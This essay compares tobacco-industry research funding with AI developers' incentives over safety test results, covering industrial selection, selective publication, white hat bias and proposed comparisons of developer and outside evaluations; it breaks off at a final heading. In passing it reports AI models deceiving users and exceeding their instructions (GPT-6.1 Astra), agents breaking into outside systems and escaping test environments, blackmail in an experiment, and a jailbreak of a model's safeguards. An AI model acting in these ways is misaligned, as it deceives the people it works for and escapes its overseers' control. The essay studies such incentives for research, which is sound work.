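In 1954 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had persuaded the companies' heads that funding science would serve them better than shunning it.

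The companies told the public that the committee would study tobacco and health, especially the alleged link between smoking and lung cancer, with advice from scientists who had no stake in cigarettes. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* finds that the committee rarely supported research that might reveal such a link. In 1959, the committee's scientific director listed heredity first among its research areas.

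The Council had a board of respected scientists that reviewed some of its grants, but from 1966 tobacco industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the Council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects". Bero reports that lawyers helped choose projects, design the research and publicise the results.

Lawyers were useful partly because the companies could claim that research supervised by lawyers was legally privileged and withhold it from people suing them. Lawyers also needed expert witnesses. In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote that the Council had begun as a public relations effort, and that the industry also used special projects to look for scientists and doctors who could testify on its side in court or before legislators. A company can find such witnesses without changing anyone's mind,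 by giving grants to many scientists and calling on those whose views turn out to be helpful.

*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, an analysis of Brown & Williamson's documents, concludes that scientific merit played little role in choosing projects. The American Cancer Society, which opposes smoking, helped fund tobacco research by Bero, the paper's first author, but anyone can check the documents she quotes.

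Three tobacco companies founded a later organisation, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988. It had separate procedures for choosing projects, which makes the companies' priorities easier to see. From 1989 to 1993, it spent $11.2 million on projects reviewed by a board of scientists and $4.0 million on projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives.

Seventy percent of the projects the scientists reviewed were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two thirds of the projects the executives reviewed were about second-hand smoke, but most of these measured how much smoke people breathed, not whether it made them ill. Bero suggests that the companies wanted data to support their claim that people breathed too little smoke for it to matter. Six scientists funded by the Center testified at government hearings, and all six supported the industry's position.

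The companies' influence went beyond choosing whom to fund. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one study the Center had funded. In an earlier study by the same research organisation, the industry's trade association had chosen where researchers measured the smoke.

A 1998 legal settlement dissolved both the Council and the Center. Two years later Philip Morris started a research programme with a similar structure, and three of its six scientific advisers had worked with the Center. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that a 2006 court ruling banned US tobacco companies from re-creating the dissolved organisations in form or function.

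### Research on other causes of disease

Much of the research that tobacco companies paid for was about causes of disease other than smoking. Critics call this distraction research. Law firms that represented the companies funded studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of how stress and low-protein diets affect health. The companies also promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer and, according to Tobacco in Australia, on air pollution and "sick buildings".

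Some of these findings were true and important. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and people who work with it need to know. But a single case can depend on several causes at once, so finding another cause of a disease doesn't necessarily mean that smoking caused fewer cases. It's easy to miss this and treat causes as shares of a fixed total, so that each new one seems to reduce smoking's share.

Suppose that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10 and asbestos multiplies it by 5, so that a smoker who works with asbestos has 50 times the ordinary risk. If these workers had never smoked, they would have 5 times the ordinary risk, so 90% of their cancers would not have happened. If they had never worked with asbestos, they would have 10 times the ordinary risk, so 80% of their cancers would not have happened. The percentages add up to more than 100, and discovering that asbestos is dangerous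 does not make smoking any less dangerous.

Distraction research was also useful in court. A lawyer defending a tobacco company only has to show that something else might have caused one person's cancer, not that smoking is safe.

Nobody can detect this strategy by checking studies one at a time, because each may be accurate and worth doing. The bias is in which questions get funded. A government that funded the same asbestos study would have done nothing wrong, and it would probably have funded research on smoking too.

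### Industrial selection

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner used a mathematical model to show how a company can mislead a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Scientists in the model test treatments, share their results and gradually learn which treatment works better. They use different methods, some of which tend to favour the company's product. The company gives money to scientists who already use those methods and otherwise leaves them alone. The funded scientists can then run more experiments, so their results make up more of the evidence that everyone sees. They also become more successful, and new scientists copy their methods.

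A simpler calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 10% of the scientists in a field use a favourable method, and that everyone would publish at the same rate without company money. The company's grants multiply the output of the favoured group by r. When scientists retire, universities replace them in proportion to the papers each group has published, and the newcomers keep the methods they learned. Then:

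odds of the favoured method after t generations = starting odds × rᵗ

| Generations of scientists | Share using the favoured method if grants raise output by half (r = 1.5) | Share if grants double output (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 47% |
| 5 | 46% | 78% |

No scientist in this example changes their mind or their method. Replacing a generation of scientists takes decades, but the published record shifts as soon as the favoured 10% double their output, because they then write 18% of the papers.

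Holman and Bruner's main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1970s and 1980s gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. Researchers could test such a drug by counting extra beats, which takes few patients and little time, or by counting deaths, which takes a large, expensive trial. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so they looked effective in tests that counted them.

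According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to find their drugs safe and effective, and these scientists often became prominent as a result. Then, in 1989, a large trial funded by the US government found that patients taking either of two of these drugs had died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo.

The scientists who counted heartbeats may have been sincere. Many had probably chosen the method before any company paid them, so a rule against changing results for money would not have prevented the problem. Disclosure would have helped only a little, because readers would have learned who had company money but not who had failed to get it.

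The method might have become popular even without company money, because counting heartbeats is quicker and cheaper than counting deaths. Holman and Bruner's model shows that selection can mislead a field, but we can't use it to work out how much of the mistake about heart drugs was due to selection.

In principle, we could separate selection from persuasion by comparing the papers scientists wrote before and after their first grant from a company. If the company selects scientists who already agree with it, their earlier papers should favour its product. If the money changes their views, their papers should become more favourable after the grant. Barnes and Bero compared different authors with each other, so they couldn't run this test.

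### Sharing only the convenient studies

A company can also mislead people with research that it had no part in. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2020) models a propagandist who never invents or alters a result. In the model, scientists test whether a new treatment is better than an old one and share all their results with each other. The propagandist passes on to policymakers only the studies in which, by bad luck, the new treatment did no better.

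If the old treatment is known to succeed 50% of the time and the new one actually succeeds 55% of the time, small studies will often miss the difference. The table shows what happens if scientists test the new treatment on a total of 1,000 patients, divided into studies of different sizes. A study shows no advantage if the treatment succeeds in half of its patients or fewer.

| Patients in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study shows no advantage | Studies the propagandist can expect to share |
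|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 50 | 20 | 28% | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 18% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | Almost certainly none |

The unlucky small studies are also further from the truth. Those with ten patients average a 42% success rate, while those with a hundred average about 48%.

Suppose a policymaker hears directly from a fifth of the scientists, whatever they found, and gets the rest of the evidence from the propagandist. With ten-patient studies, the new treatment will appear to succeed about 46% of the time, so the policymaker will wrongly prefer the old treatment. With hundred-patient studies, it will appear to succeed about 52% of the time, which is still too low but leads to the right choice. The scientists see all the results and can work out that the true figure is about 55%.

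A funder that wants to make propaganda harder should therefore pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. A company that wants material for propaganda should instead pay for many small studies of its own, all of which may be honest, and publish the ones it likes.

The tobacco industry did something similar with *Reports on Tobacco and Health Research*, a newsletter for doctors and researchers. At the National Academies workshop, the public health professor David Michaels described one of its headlines, "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men", and an item about a study that supposedly found that small babies were less likely to die if their mothers smoked.

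Passive smoking was well suited to this strategy because its effect on any one person is small. A large European study found that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, an increase that a small study could easily miss. About 20% of the peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported results that weren't statistically significant. Bero uses this figure to answer the industry's complaint that journals rejected such results, but it also means the industry had plenty of real studies to choose from.

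The policymaker in the model takes the propagandist's studies at face value. Someone who knew that the propagandist was selecting them would discount them or ask to see the rest, so this kind of propaganda works better when people don't know its source. The tobacco industry sponsored six published collections of conference papers on passive smoking, and two of them did not disclose this. None of the six was peer reviewed, but the industry cited them as if they had been.

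### Technology companies and academic AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argued that technology companies' strategies for funding universities were similar to the tobacco industry's strategies for funding health research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites Abdalla and Abdalla's finding that most of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or awards from one.

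That category is broad enough to include both a professor who won a small award fifteen years ago and one whose whole laboratory depends on Google. Counting the people in it also shows only how common the ties are, whereas Barnes and Bero measured whether authors with ties reached different conclusions.

Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching AI policies. They compare such arguments with the tobacco industry's demands for more proof. Five of the article's seventeen authors had company positions that it did not list, and one was a vice-president at Meta. The article now has a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations, but the note does not identify those affiliations.

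The authors should have disclosed their positions. But people can ask for evidence sincerely, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes this argument as part of one camp. The tobacco comparison is persuasive only because the companies' documents showed what they privately wanted, and nobody has a comparable collection of documents from AI developers.

The best count of company ties covers research on language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the author affiliations listed on 58,687 papers. Nearly 28% had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still more than a third in 2024.

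About a tenth of these papers came entirely from companies, and the great majority were collaborations between companies and universities. Company authors were more common at the most prestigious conferences, appearing on 35% of papers at EMNLP, a leading conference, compared with 18% of workshop papers.

The count leaves out academics who take a company's money but work only for a university, so it understates how common financial ties are. Conferences in the field did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its grants or fellowships, but they found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, because one counts people and the other counts papers, though one would expect most recipients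 to publish something.

In another respect, the count overstates the problem, because it includes papers that draw no conclusion about whether a company's products are safe. A paper on translating Finnish more accurately, for example, may have an author from Google. By contrast, all 106 reviews that Barnes and Bero studied were about whether the sponsor's product harmed people. Bosten and Kleinberg did not compare the conclusions of papers with and without company authors, but they suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would help separate selection from persuasion.

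### Computing power and access to models

Academics depend on AI developers for access to models as well as for grants. Tobacco researchers could buy cigarettes in a shop and recruit smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but researchers who study a leading AI model usually have to use it through the developer's own service, under the developer's terms. Large experiments are expensive, so free credits for computing or for using a model can determine who gets to run them. Some questions also require a version of the model without its usual safeguards, or access to its internal workings, which only the developer can provide.

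A developer could therefore practise industrial selection without giving anyone a grant. It could offer credits and special access to researchers whose methods tend to produce results it likes, and charge the others full price. Bosten and Kleinberg argue that the need for data and computing power makes universities vulnerable, but they counted only affiliations, so their figures can't show whether any developer selects researchers this way. Models that anyone can download partly avoid the problem, because researchers can test them without the developer's permission if they can afford the computers.

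The nearest documented case comes from social media. The two academics who led Meta's research collaboration on the 2020 US election already had ties to the company. They could choose colleagues only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing programme, and every experimental design needed Meta's approval. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the observer appointed to oversee the project called this "independence by permission".

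Meta's conditions excluded researchers who had never worked with the company. Those who took part got data that others couldn't, and top journals tend to publish work with large datasets, so the project probably helped their careers. Holman and Bruner described the same feedback, with money instead of data. Meta had legitimate reasons to be careful with its users' data, and its conditions don't prove that the results were wrong.

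Technology companies have also supported research that resembles the tobacco industry's work on other causes of disease. Facebook argued, based on a study it ran, that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" to discourage people from sharing bad content. Users probably share some of the blame, and the labels may help, but such research keeps attention on users' behaviour and away from how the companies design their products.

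Selective sharing would be easy in AI because many experiments are small. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, about one in eight 20-run experiments will show no misbehaviour. A company could circulate those results, and its critics could circulate the ones with unusually high rates.

AI companies differ from tobacco companies most in what they tell the public. For decades tobacco executives denied that their products were dangerous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may have had commercial reasons for signing, but it would be hard to argue that their companies want researchers to find no danger in AI at all. A company that warns about AI in general can still want researchers to find that its own latest model is safe.

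## Whether AI developers gain from reassuring or alarming findings

An AI developer can profit from one alarming finding and lose money on another. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its unreleased Astra model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules. OpenAI tightened its security and launched the model about two weeks later as GPT-6 Astra, describing it as "state-of-the-art" in areas including cybersecurity. At the end of September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was deceptive and went beyond its instructions. Some customers will pay for hacking skill even though it is dangerous, but customers don't want to buy an agent that lies to them.

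### Who gains from which finding

The table lists what each party could gain or lose from bad news about a model. The entries are inferences from each party's position, and nobody has measured how strongly people act on these incentives.

| | The model has a dangerous capability | The model behaves badly | The safeguards are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Advertises a powerful product, but may force a restricted launch | Delays the launch and worries customers | Delays the launch, with no sales value |
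| Safety team | Strengthens its case for staff and computing power | Does the same, but may reflect badly on colleagues who trained the model | Embarrasses the team if it built the safeguards |
| Individual researcher | Makes a notable paper, but may reduce the value of any shares | Makes the most striking paper, with the same risk to shares | Earns credit for whoever breaks them |
| Non-profit evaluator | Attracts attention and funding, but may strain relations with the company | Does the same | Does the same |

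Safety staff have reasons to favor both reassuring and alarming findings. A team may look unnecessary if it never finds a problem, but it may lose its influence over launches if it finds one in every model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that a catastrophe would harm outside scientists too, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from faster AI development. A researcher with shares in the company therefore has a reason to want the launch to go ahead, even if an alarming paper would do more for their reputation.

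Surveys could measure whether researchers feel more pressure to produce reassuring findings or alarming ones. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and ethics, many of whom reported tensions with their mentors, institutions or sectors. But the survey was about obstacles to research with human participants, and about 71% of the respondents worked in academia, so it provides little evidence about pressure on a developer's staff.

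A non-profit evaluator has an incentive to be tactful because it needs access from developers, but also to sound alarming because it needs readers and funders to think its work matters. Cotra, who works for the evaluator METR, wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind their judgements so that companies can't get away with hiring "overly-friendly" ones. She says the views are her own, though more outside investigations would mean more work for METR.

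### Why companies would want reassuring results

A developer earns nothing from a model's customers until the model goes on sale. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August, up from $47 billion in May, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn summarises. If a new model added 10% to sales at that rate, each month of delay would cost the company about $540 million in revenue. The 10% is invented to illustrate how much a developer might give up when a tester asks for another month.

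Competition makes delay more expensive, because customers can switch to a rival's newer model. It also shortens the time available for testing. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) calls OpenAI's pace "breakneck". The company launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

A stock market listing gives a developer another reason to prefer reassuring findings, because a bad test result just before the listing could lower its share price. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, as *Fortune* reported that month in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...". Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May.

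Listing on a stock exchange also gives a company a reason to disclose risks. Investors in the United States can sue if a company's prospectus leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. A company can publish the resulting long list of general warnings without reporting a worse score on any particular test.

Regulation can also give developers a reason to prefer low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and fines them for breaking the commitments in them. A developer therefore takes a legal risk each time a model scores above a threshold in its framework, and the risk is greater if the thresholds are precise and strict than if they are vague.

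Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, argues that profit may influence whether AI companies study and report risks, as it did in the tobacco industry. One of her examples is Meta, which reportedly submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark instead of the version it released. The tuning would have made the model look more capable rather than safer, but a company that tunes a model for one kind of test could do so for another.

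False reassurance can hurt a developer commercially. If an approved model does obvious damage, its developer pays for the damage and loses customers. The pressure to reassure should therefore be strongest for harms that would appear years later or that nobody could trace to the model.

### Why alarm might pay

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI developers gain from alarming findings. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulator. Sacks claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and free models as competitors.

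Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the government. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker had just criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. If Baker is right about the effect, alarm has a large commercial cost, which is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic spreads it for profit.

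Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks alarming people helps sell products. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to a few selected organisations and warned about the model's hacking abilities. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Five months later, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, launched its own model with a "Critical" cybersecurity rating.

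Hiscott mentions another cynical reading, in which executives exaggerate the danger so that regulators will see them as the only people who can deal with it. The companies would then have more control over their own supervision.

A reputation for worrying about safety may also attract customers. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* links Anthropic's emphasis on safety to its success with big businesses. The same reputation may help with recruitment, since people who fear AI might prefer an employer that shares their fear. But customers and recruits want a company that handles danger well, which gives developers more reason to look careful than to report frightening results. A company that seems to ignore its own warnings can also lose staff, as OpenAI lost David Robinson.

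Anthropic rejects these criticisms. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that harming startups would make no sense because they are among the company's most important customers. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. In August 2026, Amodei added that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. He also said that the public distrusts AI companies mainly because they haven't delivered what they promised.

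The exemption is a good answer for small startups but a weaker one for a company just above the limit. If complying cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.03% for one earning $65 billion. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it also said the bill would formalise what it and other large developers already do, so its own extra cost may be small. The law could therefore give Anthropic a slight advantage over mid-sized rivals, whether or not anyone intended it. Kahn accepts that big companies comply more cheaply but doubts that this matters much, since San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

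Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, it wouldn't follow that the tests in its system cards exaggerate the risks. He is describing lobbying, and general warnings or experiments on older models are enough for that.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for instructions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

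The company's own staff did the testing that the release depended on, and the result stopped the release. This is good evidence that developers don't always find what they need to find.

The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it appears, though. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a new model. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted that month in "AI #195". OpenAI seems to have lost a month or two of upgrade sales. A smaller company with no other product would have faced a much harder choice.

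The developer's commercial interests also matched its safety concerns. GPT-6.1 Astra's main improvement was supposed to be its ability to work without human help, and people who leave an agent alone with their files will be angry if it lies about what it did. How a developer handles a serious flaw that customers would never notice would be a better test of its integrity.

We also don't know how unusual the decision was. OpenAI confirmed it only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it, and may or may not have announced it otherwise. Developers may have quietly dropped other models, and others may have passed narrowly.

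The episode was bad publicity for OpenAI. Gangwar's headline was about the model lying, cheating and opening apps without permission, which OpenAI would not want people to associate with an unsupervised assistant. The company may have gained some credit for caution, but that is unlikely to be why it cancelled a launch.

Developers have accepted other delays this year. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. These pauses are more convincing than speeches because the companies lost time to competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much time they lost or how they would otherwise have used it.

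### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's experience in June shows how a company talks about a finding when its sales depend on it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) explains that the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it do cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse.

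The government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. It allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order a few days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable came back on 1 July, after nineteen days.

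Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) played down the finding. The company wrote that the bypass technique had turned up only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. In April, when it was withholding Claude Mythos from the general public, Anthropic had stressed the danger of the model's hacking abilities.

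That change of emphasis is consistent with the company's incentives, but both statements can be true. A model may be dangerous without safeguards and ordinary with them, and Anthropic had said when it launched Fable that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with the company in an open letter. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that the security expert Katie Moussouris read the research paper behind the dispute and concluded that the government's order harmed US cybersecurity. Her opinion is useful, but it is not an independent review, because Anthropic had picked her and shown her the paper privately.

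The shutdown fits poorly with Sacks's theory that Anthropic's warnings were a plan to burden competitors. Anthropic had long argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and it became the first company to have its models blocked. However, the administration was already fighting Anthropic over other matters, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Transformer couldn't tell whether the order was meant to address safety concerns or to hurt a company the administration disliked. If it was the latter, other developers can learn less from it.

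Developers will probably conclude that one jailbreak report can get a product taken off the market. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body for AI, if what they share can trigger enforcement. Withholding information wouldn't have kept Anthropic's product on the market, because the jailbreak report came from researchers at another company. Limiting who can test its safeguards would protect a developer better, but it would be worse for everyone else.

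### The legal costs of disclosure

Regulators have since given developers more reason to be cautious about what they publish. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026). The European Commission plans to investigate the same two companies, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

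In November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity ("OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", *Claims Journal*, November). If it succeeds, general warnings, which used to carry little risk for developers, will also harm them. Even if it fails, company lawyers will probably review executives' speeches more carefully.

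Saying too little can also lead to court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI". A company that thinks only about money will therefore compare two costs, and stay silent if:

chance that the finding comes out anyway × cost of being caught hiding it < cost of disclosing it

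If being caught hiding a finding would harm a developer five times as much as disclosing it, staying silent does the developer less harm on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. The chance is probably higher than that when an agent has hacked an outside victim, but it may be much lower for a worrying result from an internal test.

A company that publishes alarming findings is acting against its commercial incentive to conceal them, or it places a high value on its reputation. A law that required companies to report specific tests, with large penalties for omitting them, would weaken that incentive.

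### White hat bias

Motives other than money also distort research. Cope and Allison, in *White hat bias* (2010), defined the term as the distortion of information in the service of "what may be perceived to be righteous ends". They studied obesity research, where many scientists wanted people to drink fewer sugary drinks and more mothers to breastfeed.

They took two studies of sugary drinks that had some statistically significant results and some non-significant ones, and looked at how later papers described them. According to figures quoted in Lusk's *Do Scientists Mislead?*, 84.3% of the papers citing the first study exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on such drinks reduces obesity, while 3.5% understated it. Of the papers citing the second, 66.7% exaggerated the evidence and none understated it. Such a lopsided pattern points to bias rather than carelessness.

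The figures describe how scientists cited other people's work. They don't show that anyone distorted their own experiments, and Cope and Allison only conjectured that righteous zeal was the cause. Authors may also exaggerate earlier findings because a clear effect makes a better introduction to their own paper. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* describes a similarly ambiguous case. Of 437 articles citing a trial of the COVID-19 drug remdesivir, 55.8% reported only the drug's benefits and 6.4% only its harms. The writers may have wanted to save lives, but the manufacturer's interest in selling the drug may also have influenced them.

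Social pressure is another possible cause. *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* suggests that nutrition researchers who agree with the food industry risk stigma and exclusion from expert committees, though it calls its suggestions "pure guesswork".

An accusation of white hat bias can itself serve an industry. The American Beverage Association, a trade group for drinks companies, publicised Cope and Allison's findings in *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. Companies have reason to welcome the claim that their critics are too idealistic, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

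Commercial bias may also be larger. *Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research* (2018) compared the two explanations using 133 articles on whether sugary drinks damage health. A "strong" or "qualified" conclusion that they do appeared in 82% of independent studies and 7% of industry-related ones. The odds of a weak or null conclusion were 57 times higher in industry-related studies (interval 7 to 462). The review concludes that the industry-related studies were biased.

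The 75-point gap alone can't establish the review's conclusion. It would be the same if the independent researchers had exaggerated and the industry's had been accurate, or if both had been slightly biased. But a scientific consensus on the harm emerged over the period, and that supports the conclusion. There is no such consensus on most AI risks, so if outside testers report more danger than developers do, we can't tell from the difference who is wrong.

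White hat bias could plausibly affect AI safety researchers. Many of them, and many of the donors who pay for their work, believe that AI could kill everyone. To someone who believes that, an exaggerated warning may seem justified if it gets people's attention, and a reassuring result may seem irresponsible to publicise. Donors can also get more alarming results without asking for them, by funding the people who are most worried. Industrial selection works the same way when the funder is a company.

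Good intentions can also favour reassuring findings. Amodei talks about AI curing cancer, and an employee who believes this may feel that each month of delay means more deaths. Another may believe that their company must stay ahead of its rivals because it is more responsible. Either could approve a model of doubtful safety in good conscience, without thinking of their shares. AI research in general has also paid little attention to harm. Hiscott cites a 2022 analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any possible negative effects.

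Researchers could test for white hat bias in AI with few resources by copying Cope and Allison's method. They would take a safety experiment with mixed or heavily qualified results, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and classify every paper that cites it. Some papers might give the highest blackmail rate without mentioning that the researchers built the scenario to produce blackmail. Others might dismiss the result without mentioning that several developers' models resorted to blackmail. If the errors ran mostly in one direction, we would know which way the literature leans, though not why.

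### A hypothesis and how to refute it

The evidence so far suggests the hypothesis that safety test results lean towards reassurance when a company's release depends on the test, and towards alarm when no release does, as with a research paper on an older model or on several companies' models. Nobody has tested this hypothesis.

To test it, researchers would collect cases in which a developer and an outside team measured the same behaviour in the same model with similar effort. For each case they would calculate:

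D = developer's rate of bad results − outside team's rate

The hypothesis predicts that D will average below zero for tests that decide a release and above zero for other tests. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't refute it, because the hypothesis describes a tendency, which allows exceptions. The hypothesis would be wrong if D averaged about zero in both groups, over enough cases to rule out a difference of more than a few percentage points, or if developers were harsher than outsiders on tests that decide a release.

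Small experiments can't reliably show whether developers and outside teams get different results. If a developer found bad behaviour in 10% of runs and an outside team found it in 15%, each would need about 680 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 runs each, the developer would expect to find two cases and the outside team three.

Comparing different kinds of test could also mislead. Developers use release tests to check whether a model crosses a set threshold, while researchers use demonstrations to find out whether a behavior can occur at all, so demonstrations would look more alarming even if nobody stood to gain from the results. The fairest comparison would use the same test in both settings. A developer could run it on a model it was about to sell and on one it had already retired, and an outside team could repeat both runs.

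Outsiders may also be biased, so the comparison also needs positive controls, which here are a few models trained to misbehave at a fixed rate that neither team knows. A team would tend to report a rate below the true one if it wanted reassuring findings, and above it if it wanted alarming ones.

Published scores provide a cruder check on whether developers adjust their tests to get models approved. If they do, scores should cluster just below the developers' own thresholds, as small drug companies' results clustered at the threshold for significance. One of Mythos 5.1's virology scores fell just above the threshold, which was inconvenient for its developer, but it would take dozens of such scores to see a pattern.

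## Comparing developers' results with outside evaluators' results

Comparing a developer's results with an outside team's can isolate a sponsor effect only if the two teams differ in nothing but what they stand to gain from the answer. Oostrom came close to such a comparison for drugs, but nobody has made one for AI models on a useful scale.

Both teams would need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on or off. They would also need equal computing budgets and time, and equally skilled staff. Neither team could see the other's results before writing its own conclusion.

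Researchers who compare a developer's results with an outside evaluator's face a hard choice about how much freedom to give each team. If both teams run identical code and follow identical grading rules, they will get the same result apart from chance, because the study leaves no room for bias. If each team designs its own test, any gap might come from differences in skill rather than bias. Researchers could run several versions of the study, with the teams sharing more of the test design in each successive version.

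| What the teams share | What each team decides | What a consistent gap could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question, such as whether the model could help make a weapon | Design, elicitation, grading and conclusion | The whole sponsor effect, mixed with differences in skill |
| The question and the tasks | Elicitation, grading and conclusion | Whether one team tries harder to get a high score |
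| The transcripts of a finished test | Grading and conclusion | Whether one team reads ambiguous behaviour more kindly |
| The graded results | The conclusion | Spin |

The last two versions are cheap, since nobody has to run the model again.

People who work for developers also differ from people who work for outside evaluators. Employees know the model better, and someone who worries about AI may prefer to work for an evaluator. To remove these differences, researchers could recruit graders, have a developer pay a random half of them and a group of its critics pay the rest, and compare the grades. But a week's fee is a much weaker financial interest than shares in the company, so finding no effect wouldn't tell us much about employees.

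### How many comparisons it would take

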